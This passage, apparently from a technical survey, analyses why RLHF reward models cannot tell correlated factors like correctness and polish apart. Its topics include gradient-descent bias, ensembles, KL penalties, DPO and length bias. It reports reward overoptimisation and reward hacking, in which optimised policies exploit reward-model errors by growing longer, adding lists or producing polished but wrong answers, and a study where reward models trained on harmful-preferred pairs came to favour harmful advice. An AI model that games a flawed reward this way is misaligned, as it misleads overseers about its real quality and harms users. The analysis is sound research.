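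Simulated labeling errors can be much less harmful than human ones. Suppose one response is a point more correct than another but less polished, and 88% of well-informed people would choose it. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, 80% still favor the more correct response. Suppose instead that half the labelers can't judge correctness and choose whichever response is more polished. Only 44% of the labels then favor the more correct response, so a reward model trained on them would learn to prefer the more polished one, even though the data include a pair where correctness and polish conflict. None of the four kinds of noise that Tien and colleagues tested depends on a misleading feature in this way.

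Simulations can also exaggerate the problem. Tien and colleagues generated recordings by replacing an expert's actions with random ones, which makes a robot worse at nearly everything at once, so many factors rise and fall together. Their experiments show what a reward model can learn from such data, but finding out how closely real preference data resemble their recordings requires examining the responses that people actually compare.

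## Which of the equally good rewards training selects

Even when people's comparisons don't determine how to weigh one factor against another, training returns a single reward function with a definite tradeoff between them. That tradeoff depends partly on the starting weights, the optimiser and the scale of each factor. In a language model, it also depends on what the network learned before preference training.

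### How gradient descent fills the gap

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For a linear reward, the step after one comparison is

w ← w + η(1 − p)Δz

where Δz is the winner's factor values minus the loser's, p is the probability that the current weights give to the actual winner, and η is a small positive number. An unexpected result makes p small and the step large. But the step is always a multiple of Δz, so the total of all the steps lies in the span of the factor differences, and the component of w outside that span keeps its initial value. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives the same argument for linear regression. Geometrically, as *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) shows for regression, training ends at the fitting solution closest to where it started.

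In the correctness-and-polish example, where the labels determine only that the two weights add up to 2, every step changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from (0, 0), they stay equal and end at (1, 1). The raters cared only about correctness, so the equal split comes from the algorithm and not from them. Other ways of training on the same labels give other answers:

| Training procedure | Final weights (correctness, polish) | Predicted share preferring a response one point less correct, two points more polished |
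|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 73% |
| Gradient descent from (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 12% |
| Gradient descent from (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 98% |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0), polish on a scale ten times finer | (0.02, 1.98) | 98% |
| The same, with the Adam optimiser | (0.18, 1.82) | 97% |

Only the second procedure gives the true share, 12%, and it does so by luck. The last two rows give the weights per original point of polish. On the finer scale, polish differs by ten times as many points in every pair. Its weight therefore grows ten times as fast, and each unit of weight also changes the reward ten times as much, so polish ends up with 100 times the influence of correctness. Adam, a popular optimiser, adapts the step for each weight to the typical size of its gradient, which removes one of the two factors of ten.

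If the better response wins every comparison, no finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights keep growing during training. According to results that *Deep learning* (2021) reviews, their direction approaches the one that separates winners from losers by the widest margin. In the example, that direction is again (1, 1). Starting at (1, −1) only delays this, because the difference between the weights stays at 2 while their sum keeps rising.

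### Regularisation as a choice of tradeoff

To stop a model from fitting noise, developers often add a penalty such as λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss. A component outside the span adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so the penalty drives it to zero regardless of the starting weights. The squared length of (1, 1) is 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0) and 10 for (3, −1), so even a tiny penalty selects equal weights, each slightly below 1. A developer who sets λ to reduce overfitting therefore also sets the relative weight of correctness and polish, probably without noticing.

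A penalty on the absolute values, |w₁| + |w₂|, instead equals 2 for (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), so it doesn't favor any of them. But if polish differed by 10% more than correctness in every pair, training with this penalty would put all the weight on polish. How a developer parameterizes the weights can have a similar effect without any penalty. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) writes each weight as a product of two parameters and finds that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent from near zero then leads to a sparse solution, in which most weights are zero.

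Stopping training early is also a form of regularisation. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) explains that in linear regression it acts like a penalty that weakens in proportion to the number of steps. This matters when factors are strongly but not perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the comparisons carry 19 times as much information about the sum of the weights as about their difference, and gradient descent from zero learns the sum 19 times as fast (if reward gaps are small). Suppose the true weights are ¼ and ¾. When the learned sum reaches 95% of its true value, the learned difference is only 15% of its true value, and the learned tradeoff is about 1.2 instead of 3. Training for ten times as many steps would bring the tradeoff to 2.3, but at the earlier point only about 1% of the possible reduction in loss remains. A developer who stops when the loss levels off would therefore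 probably stop too soon to learn the right tradeoff.

### Features that are easy to use

A reward model computes its score by multiplying its representation of the response by a list of weights. If developers trained only those weights, the argument about spans would apply directly, with differences in representation replacing differences in factors. They usually train the earlier layers too, so the result has no equally simple formula.

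The closest analogue is the neural tangent kernel, a function that describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. For very wide networks, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, and the network learns each of the kernel's eigenfunctions at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, much as gradient descent learned the sum of the weights before the difference. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses linear networks trained on clustered data in which a misleading feature dominates most examples. The network learns that feature early because it has a large eigenvalue. The feature also keeps more influence after training converges, provided the examples within each cluster vary enough. Experiments with non-linear networks on images gave similar results.

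A network's reliance on a feature depends on how easily the network can use it, as well as on how well it predicts the labels. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties availability and predictivity in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They built datasets of 3,200 examples with two features, one of which predicted the label 90% of the time. The other was no more predictive, but they made it more available by multiplying it by a larger number before mixing the two into the network's input. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one, and with enough amplification they did so even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

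The finer polish scale drastically changed the linear reward, but linear models were relatively unbiased in these tests because the two features often conflicted in Hermann and colleagues' data. The labels therefore determined the best linear weights at any scale. When the factors are perfectly correlated, the scale matters even for a linear model.

A bias toward simpler rules may also affect which reward training selects. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of the rule plus the length of the data once the rule is known. Suppose a rule for correctness takes 500 bits more to describe than a rule for polish, but shortens the data by an extra 0.02 bits per comparison. The correctness rule then gives a shorter total only after 25,000 comparisons. If correctness and polish always vary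 together, the correctness rule doesn't shorten the data any further, so the polish rule gives the shorter total no matter how many comparisons there are.

These studies all concern ordinary classification or regression. The Bradley-Terry loss is a classification loss applied to score differences, so reward models seem likely to have similar biases, but the strength of those biases in language has to be measured separately.

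### What the pretrained model contributes

A reward model starts from a pretrained language model. *LEVI* (2024) describes a simple case in which a pretrained model gives weight to a misleading feature that never appears in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning may leave that weight in place, as one would expect from the argument about spans.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of inheritance in real reward models. The researchers used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. In tests of ten leading reward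 models on 27 positive versions of the question, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed for 27 negative versions, such as questions about the worst thing ever, as one would expect if the models differ in what they value. The underlying language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

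To rule out other causes, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models narrowed during the first third of training but not after that. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the final gap, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. This suggests weak identification, in which the comparisons evidently contain some information about these values, but not much. A reward model trained from a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000, although that team had used a regulariser that preserves more of the original language model.

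### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) was the main early test of how much a learned reward depends on chance. The Google team pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

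The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest models averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The researchers then used each model to pick the best of several responses. When two of the largest models chose among 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they didn't. On average, a model scored the summaries it picked at 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models from a different pretraining run scored the same picks at 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the model that chose them. Models from the same run scored them at 2.63, so they shared some of its errors. Training a policy by reinforcement learning on one of the reward models increased disagreement among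 the models, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

An obvious remedy is an *ensemble*, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors differ. The Bradley-Terry loss lets each model add its own constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt. This is harmless when a model is used alone, but it makes the median or minimum of several models' scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

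Each ensemble combined the scores of five reward models, usually by taking the mean or median, or by subtracting the standard deviation from the mean so that disagreement lowers the score. When one of the largest reward models was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, the pick beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members differed in pretraining seed raised it to 90.0%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it could share the ensemble's mistakes. Ensembles also did better when judged by a separate language model not trained on those comparisons, but this judge revealed more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse.

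Some errors remained in every ensemble. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning, that share rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Training against an ensemble doubled the length of summaries, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. In a third task, where the reward model judged factual consistency, all the policies learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers.

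Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so developers have looked for cheaper ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their final layers, and others that add a small set of trainable weights for each member. In a comparison the paper cites, the second kind worked better against over-optimisation. If members share a representation that merges two factors, no final layer can separate those factors.

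### When agreement is misleading

If several reward models predict held-out comparisons equally well but rank other responses differently, their training data was not enough to determine those rankings. Collecting more of the same data helps show why, because disagreement from weak identification should shrink, while disagreement from exact non-identification can persist indefinitely.

Agreement among the members of an ensemble is much weaker evidence. Suppose a developer trains many linear rewards on the correctness-and-polish data, drawing each starting weight at random with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The final weights will cluster around (1, 1), with a standard deviation of only 0.07. Most members will predict that between 69% and 77% of people prefer the less correct, more polished response in the table, but the true figure is 12%. How much the members disagree depends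 on how widely the developer scattered the starting weights, not on how many rewards fit the labels. With a penalty on the weights, all the members would agree exactly. Starting some members at (1, −1) and others at (−1, 1) would reveal that very different rewards fit the labels equally well, because the members would end at (2, 0) and (0, 2) with the same loss.

Even reward models built on different pretrained models can share a bias. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned two leading reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, on 1,000 comparisons from a single domain, either medical or financial advice. In every comparison, the answer labeled as better was plausible but harmful, and the other was sound. A reward that favors harmful answers only in that domain would fit these labels as well as one that favors them everywhere.

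Training selected a reward close to the second. Before fine-tuning, the Llama-based model never preferred the harmful answer in the test pairs. After fine-tuning on medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from seven other domains, and after fine-tuning on financial pairs, it did so in 97%. The Qwen-based model preferred the harmful answer in more than 90% of all test pairs after either kind of training. An ensemble of the two models would therefore have shown little disagreement on most of these pairs. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the fine-tuned Llama-based models lost only about 5 points overall.

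As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the Llama-based model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labeled as preferred. The model then scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of test pairs, so most of the effect came from the harmful content. One possible explanation is that the model's representations of harmful and sound answers differ in much the same direction for medicine as for law. A training step that raises the score of harmful answers in one field would then raise it in the other. They also cite work on language models by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a general harmful solution reaches a lower loss than a narrow one for weights of the same size. Regularised training would therefore tend to produce the general solution.

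The generalisation was weaker on open-ended questions unrelated to advice, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the Llama-based versions preferred the harmful answer in only 17% and 37% of pairs. Language models generated all the training and test pairs, the same laboratory built both reward models, and almost every result comes from a single training run. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on the altered rewards, so how much the damage would affect a policy's behaviour is untested.

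## What happens when a policy is optimised against the learned reward

A reward model with the wrong tradeoff does damage only when a policy acts on its scores. The loss of true reward then depends on which responses the policy can write. In the correctness-and-polish example, the true weights are (2, 0) and every labelled pair differs equally on both factors, so any weights that add up to 2 fit the labels perfectly.

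### When the policy can choose freely

Suppose the policy can write any response whose correctness c and polish p satisfy c² + p² ≤ 1. These responses fill a disc around (0, 0). At its edge, a gain on one factor costs something on the other, as it does for a writer with limited time. A policy that maximises a linear reward picks the point on the edge that lies in the direction of the learned weights:

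| Learned weights (correctness, polish) | Response the policy picks | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (3, −1) | (0.95, −0.32) | 3.16 | 1.90 |
| (1, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 3) | (−0.32, 0.95) | 3.16 | −0.63 |

The *regret* of a policy is the true reward it loses compared with the best available policy. Here it is 0.59 for a policy optimised against equal weights and 2 for one optimised against a reward that values only polish. A developer who watched only the learned reward would not notice this loss, because the second policy scores 2 on its learned reward, the same score that the best policy gets on the true reward.

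If the policy could write only responses with equal correctness and polish, like those in the labelled pairs, all five rewards would be highest at (0.71, 0.71), the best response available, so the regret would be zero. The wrong tradeoff causes regret only because the disc also contains responses whose correctness and polish differ.

### When the policy stays close to where it started

Developers usually add a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting policy, and the best argument that correlated factors are harmless relies on this constraint. If the labelled pairs came from the starting policy, factors that are correlated in those pairs are also correlated in that policy's outputs. A policy that stays close to it therefore has little opportunity to increase one factor at the expense of the other.

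A short derivation, which does not come from a published paper, makes the argument exact when the factors have a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Let S be the covariance matrix of the factors across the starting policy's responses to a prompt, and μ their mean. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(ŵ·z/β), up to a constant, where ŵ is the learned weight vector. Multiplying a normal density by this exponential and completing the square gives another normal distribution, with the same covariance and a mean of

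μ + Sŵ/β

The true reward therefore rises by w·Sŵ/β, where w is the true weight vector.

If people compare independent pairs of responses from the starting policy, Σ, the average of ΔzΔzᵀ, equals 2S. Any error in the weights that the labels cannot reveal then satisfies S(ŵ − w) = 0, so it has no effect on where the policy goes. With unit variances and a correlation of 1, for example, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all raise both factors by 2/β and the true reward by 4/β. The gain in true reward for other correlations in the policy's responses is:

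| Learned weights | Correlation 1 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4/β | 4/β | 4/β |
| (1, 1) | 4/β | 3.8/β | 1/β |
| (0, 2) | 4/β | 3.6/β | −2/β |

At a correlation of 0.9, optimising a reward that gives no weight to correctness still achieves 90% of the gain, because this policy's more polished answers are usually also more correct.

The same conclusion holds if regret includes the KL penalty. A lemma in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that this regret equals β times the KL divergence between the policy that is optimal for the learned reward and the one that is optimal for the true reward. For normal factors, this works out to

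(ŵ − w)ᵀS(ŵ − w) / (2β)

With weights (0, 2) and a correlation of 0.9, the regret is 0.4/β, compared with the 2/β that the best policy achieves after the penalty is subtracted. Since S is half of Σ, the formula contains the same squared error that training on the comparisons keeps small. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99, the guarantee on that error was too weak to show which of two factors mattered more. But it still limits the regret to 0.0025/β, about 1% of what the best policy gains, so a developer can lose very little despite not knowing the tradeoff.

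### What the favourable result depends on

The last column of the table shows what happens when the policy's responses don't resemble the labelled ones. For example, people might have compared another model's answers, in which correctness and polish were highly correlated, while the policy answers harder prompts, where the two are negatively correlated. If the correlation there is −0.5, optimising for polish lowers the true reward from the start.

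The fitted reward may also be non-linear. If all the labelled responses lie on the line p = c, the reward 2c + 5(p − c)² fits the labels perfectly. If the starting policy's factors have a correlation of only 0.9, then for any β up to 2, the 5(p − c)² term grows at least as fast as the penalty for leaving the line. No optimal policy exists in that case, because some policy further from the line always scores higher, even after the penalty.

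The normal distribution is itself a strong assumption. At β = 0.1, the formula moves polish by 20 standard deviations, and nobody knows whether a language model's answers follow a normal distribution that far out. Take a starting policy that writes responses with factor values (0, 0) and (1, 1) about equally often, except that one response in 10,000 is polished but wrong, with values (0, 3). A reward model with weights (0, 2) scores these responses at 0, 2 and 6. Their true rewards are 0, 2 and 0. The optimal policy then behaves as follows:

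| β | Learned reward | True reward | Share of responses polished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.46 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 1.24 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 99.9% |

Mild optimisation helps, because it mostly makes the policy choose (1, 1) over (0, 0), and the reward model ranks that pair correctly. Stronger optimisation leads the policy to produce the rare response. Only about two of every 10,000 random pairs from the starting policy would include it, so a dataset of ordinary size could easily leave the reward model with the wrong weights.

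Finally, the formula describes an ideal optimum, which gives no probability to responses that the starting policy could never produce. This limit offers little protection in text, because a language model gives at least some probability to every string. In image generation, training may not respect the limit at all. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, study models that turn random noise into an image by moving it along a learned path, which preference training changes. They prove that a small training step takes an image off the manifold of images the original model could produce whenever part of the resulting movement is at right angles to that manifold.

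### Why a small average error is not enough

In the rare-response example, the reward model has a mean squared error of only 0.0036 on the starting policy's responses, because it is wrong by 6 on one in 10,000 of them and exactly right on the others.

For a given distribution of data, a small enough error guarantees low regret. If every response has a probability of at least q in the data, and the mean squared error is ε, the error on any one response is at most √(ε/q). A policy that picks the highest-scoring response can therefore lose at most 2√(ε/q). But if we fix the error first, some distribution of data allows high regret. For any small ε, if the polished but wrong response has a probability of ε/36, the mean squared error is ε, but a policy optimised without a penalty always writes that response and loses 2 units of reward.

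A KL penalty weakens this argument but does not refute it. For a fixed β, the bad response becomes harmless once it is rare enough, if its score stays at 6. But a reward model can overrate a rarer response by more without raising its average error. If a response has a one-in-100-million chance of appearing and the reward model overrates it by 100 points, it adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error. At β = 1, optimisation multiplies the odds of that response relative to accurately scored ones by roughly e¹⁰⁰, so the optimal policy produces almost nothing else.

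Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a general bound that shows what is missing. If the learned rewards are bounded and their mean squared error on the starting policy's responses is ε, the regret is at most a multiple of

C · √ε

Here C is the largest factor by which a policy within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy can multiply the probability of any response. It measures *coverage*, or how well the data span the responses the optimised policy will produce. Song and colleagues point out that C can grow exponentially with the KL divergence, so limiting the divergence does not by itself guarantee a good policy.

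Developers often clip or normalise rewards during training, which keeps C finite. If all scores lie between −R and R, the optimal policy can multiply a probability by at most e^(2R/β). With R = 5 and β = 0.5, though, this limit is almost 500 million.

Optimisation also changes which errors matter. In a random sample of responses, overestimates and underestimates of the reward may roughly cancel, but a policy optimised for high scores produces overrated responses far more often than underrated ones. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) stress that optimisation therefore amplifies a preference model's errors instead of averaging over them, especially outside the region that people have labelled. Gans's (2026) economic analysis, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, similarly treats RLHF as an exponential reweighting of responses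 that can magnify a mistake in the reward.

### Four responses and a single informative comparison

Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues gives an example in which a policy trained on the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 units of reward on average, however many comparisons people make. It uses the four responses mentioned earlier, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1 on two features:

| Response | Features | True reward |
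|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

(A third feature is zero for every response and is there only so that the weights can sum to zero.) People make n − 1 comparisons of A with B and one of B with C. Only the comparison of B with C gives any information about the first feature.

As noted earlier, B wins that comparison about 27% of the time, and when it does, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive. A then scores higher than D, and B scores higher than C, so the policy picks A or B and loses at least one point compared with D. The proof also requires the votes between A and B to be reasonably balanced, and it shows that this happens at least half the time. The average loss is therefore at least 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13. When n is large, it is close to 0.27.

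Zhu and colleagues state the theorem for every n above 1, although this step of the proof assumes more than 500 comparisons. More importantly, the share of informative comparisons in their design falls as 1/n. If 1% of the comparisons were instead between B and C, a dataset of 10,000 would include 100 of them, and B would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning at least half. The theorem shows that a large number of labels doesn't by itself guarantee that RLHF succeeds, but it doesn't show that RLHF fails when every direction keeps a fixed share of the data.

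### Pessimism and coverage

Zhu and colleagues propose to choose a policy by the lowest reward it might plausibly earn. They first collect all the weight vectors within a set distance f of the estimate ŵ, where distance is the error measure from their earlier guarantee. With one prompt, they then score each response by its worst reward under any of these weights, which equals

ŵ·(z − v) − f · √((z − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(z − v))

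Here v is a reference point that the developer chooses, such as the most common feature values in the data. The second term is a deduction for uncertainty, which is large if few comparisons are between options that differ in the direction from v to z.

In the four-response example with C as the reference point, the square root is about 1 for D but at least √n for A and B. Since f shrinks roughly as 1/√n, the deduction for D disappears as the data grow, but the deductions for A and B remain. A pessimistic policy therefore avoids A and B, even if B won its only comparison with C. With few labels the policy may choose C, which is only 0.1 worse than D, and with more labels it chooses D.

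In general, the regret of the pessimistic policy is at most a multiple of f times the square-root term for the best policy. Because this term measures only how well the data cover the best policy, the data need to be informative about good responses but not about every bad one. Suppose the factor differences have unit variances and correlation ρ, and we want a guarantee for a response that is one point more correct than the reference and equally polished. The term is then 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1 when ρ is 0, 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. When ρ is 1, the term is infinite and there is no guarantee.

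Pessimism can still limit the damage in that case. On the disc, suppose the developer knows only that the weights add up to 2 and that neither is negative. The worst possible reward of a response is then twice its lower factor value, so a pessimistic policy picks (0.71, 0.71) and earns a true reward of 1.41. Gradient descent from zero also led to equal weights, but when polish was measured on a scale ten times finer, it led to (0.02, 1.98). A policy trained on those weights would earn a true reward of only 0.02. The pessimistic policy doesn't depend on the choice of scale, but it can't earn the full 2 because the developer can't tell from the labels which factor people value.

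Computing this worst case for a neural network is usually impractical. Zhu and colleagues suggest that keeping the policy near its starting point, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, has a similar effect, and they offer their analysis as a theoretical reason to do it. The similarity is loose, because a KL penalty depends on how often the starting policy writes a response, not on how much people's comparisons reveal about it. If the starting policy wrote A, B, C and D equally often, the penalty would treat all four alike, and the policy would still favour A after an unlucky label. Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak to guarantee low regret when the data cover only the best policy, a case in which explicit pessimism succeeds.

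### Reward overoptimisation

In the example with the rare response, the true reward rose and then fell as β decreased, while the learned reward kept rising. Researchers call this pattern *reward overoptimisation*. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022 by using a fixed reward model's scores, instead of people's judgements, as the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the true reward in that experiment first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declined. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the gap between the learned and true rewards to measure how far a policy exploits quirks of its reward model. In the rare-response example, this gap grew from 0.06 at β = 1 to 2.2 at β = 0.5.

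An inaccurate reward model doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the harmless constant shift as one exception and cites an analysis in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A single wrong tradeoff can produce three of these shapes. With learned weights of (0, 2), the true reward rises throughout if the policy's factors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and falls from the start if the correlation is −0.5. It rises and then falls if polished but wrong answers are rare.

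When a reward values only polish, optimisation raises correctness if the correlation between polish and correctness is 0.9 and lowers it if the correlation is −0.5. These cases are hard to reconcile with the broad claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that optimisation systematically forces a policy into the evaluator's null space, meaning changes to a response that leave its score the same. Correctness lies in this reward's null space because changing it alone doesn't affect the score.

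Aouad and colleagues ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If people make M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K, its average gain in true reward is at most

s · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2aM)))

where a is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. If a is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%. The formula also implies that developers should let K grow no faster than the logarithm of M, since beyond that they risk overoptimisation without any prospect of further gain.

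The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Each smaller model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward and ln M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favour either. For the two larger models, √ln M fitted better than ln M. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted clearly worse in every case.

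The researchers could see where the true reward peaked, so the experiment measured each model at its best. A developer who sees only the learned reward may optimise past that point. The theory also addresses having too few comparisons, rather than having comparisons that never separate two factors. Under its assumptions, more data always raises the peak true reward a little. But if the two responses in every pair differ by the same amount in correctness as in polish, more of the same data never determines how much each should count.

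A low KL divergence doesn't rule out overoptimisation. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run for a legal reasoning model in which the training reward rose between steps 15 and 45 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The reported KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007. If the model sampled its answers, a divergence that small over whole responses could change accuracy by at most about eight percentage points, so the figure is probably an average per token. After the full run, on a separate set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The result is evidence about optimising a flawed score in general, not specifically about correlated factors in preference data.

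### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It minimises

− Σ ln σ( β ln[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β ln(π/π_ref) in place of the reward, so the policy acts as its own reward model.

DPO therefore has the same problem with correlated factors. For a policy of the form π ∝ π_ref · exp(w·z/β), the difference inside σ is exactly w·Δz. If the difference in correctness equals the difference in polish in every pair, the policies with weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have the same loss, but they can behave very differently. Suppose β is 1 and the starting policy is equally likely to write either of two responses, one of which is a point less correct but two points more polished than the other. When the policy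 with weights (2, 0) writes one of these two responses, it writes the less correct one 12% of the time. For the policy with weights (0, 2), the figure is 98%.

DPO also has less control over responses that the data don't contain. Its loss includes the starting policy's probabilities, but only for responses in the labelled pairs. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, of which the starting policy writes only the first two. A DPO policy can lower the probability of both by the same factor and move the lost probability to the third. At β = 0.1, the third response can receive 63% of the probability even if the implicit reward for each of the first two is wrong by 0.1. The policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is then infinite. Ordinary RLHF with bounded rewards avoids this, because it samples from the policy during training and penalises divergence from the starting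 policy on those samples.

With a finite dataset, the preferred responses can also lose nearly all their probability. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that the lowest possible DPO loss is compatible with giving nearly all the probability to responses that never appeared in training. The loss approaches its minimum as the probability of the losing responses approaches zero, provided the winning ones keep some probability above zero. Aouad and colleagues note that other researchers have since found the overoptimisation pattern, in which performance rises and then falls, in methods that train directly on preferences.

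Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs *global coverage*, a limit on how much more likely any policy can be to produce a response than the starting policy. They also prove that global coverage is sufficient if the policy's implicit reward is accurate on the starting policy's responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a case where the implicit reward is inaccurate even with unlimited comparisons. In that case, DPO learns either the desired reward or its opposite, depending on how often people compare each pair, so global coverage alone is not sufficient.

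Song and colleagues added a KL penalty, computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy, to limit drift. In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. Unlabelled samples can be used to measure how far a policy has moved, but finding out whether people value correctness more than polish requires labels on the new responses. The DPO variants analysed in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) collect such labels after each update.

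## Correlated factors in the preference data that developers use

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls RLHF the "primary lever for non-verifiable behavior", meaning behaviour that programs cannot check as they check maths and code. This description does not establish how much of a leading model's training now depends on preference data. A language model can instead score responses against a rubric, but this has a similar weakness. In one experiment the paper cites, criteria that reward the presence of something made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and longer responses to the same prompt tended to satisfy more of them.

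Outsiders can test only public datasets and reward models, so the measurements that follow may not hold for the private ones that leading developers use.

### Length

People choose the longer of two responses somewhat more often than the shorter one. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test by Findeis and colleagues in which a language model applied the rule that longer is better. The model's choices matched 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, and 57.7% in PRISM, a dataset of 8,000 conversations with 1,400 people.

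These figures don't show how strongly length and quality are correlated. Suppose that people always choose the better response and don't care about length. If differences in length and quality follow a joint normal distribution, the longer response wins 57.7% of the time when the correlation is 0.24. If 30% of the labels are then flipped at random, a 57.7% win rate implies a correlation of 0.57. The same rate could also arise with no correlation if people like long answers. Identifying the intended reward depends on how factors vary together, but most published figures relate a single factor to the label or to the learned reward.

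In the best-known early study of length, Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that a response's length and its learned reward had a correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack, three datasets of compared answers. When they balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Bu and colleagues later applied the same method to the same dataset, and accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. Even a large drop is ambiguous, because balancing can also remove evidence that people prefer more complete answers.

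Policies can depend on length more than is apparent from the training data. Park and colleagues (2024) found that the implicit rewards of models trained with DPO correlated only weakly with length on preference data like those used in training, but substantially on responses sampled from the trained policy. Adding a length penalty made responses shorter, but length still explained between 19% and 37% of the variation in implicit reward in 11 of 12 settings.

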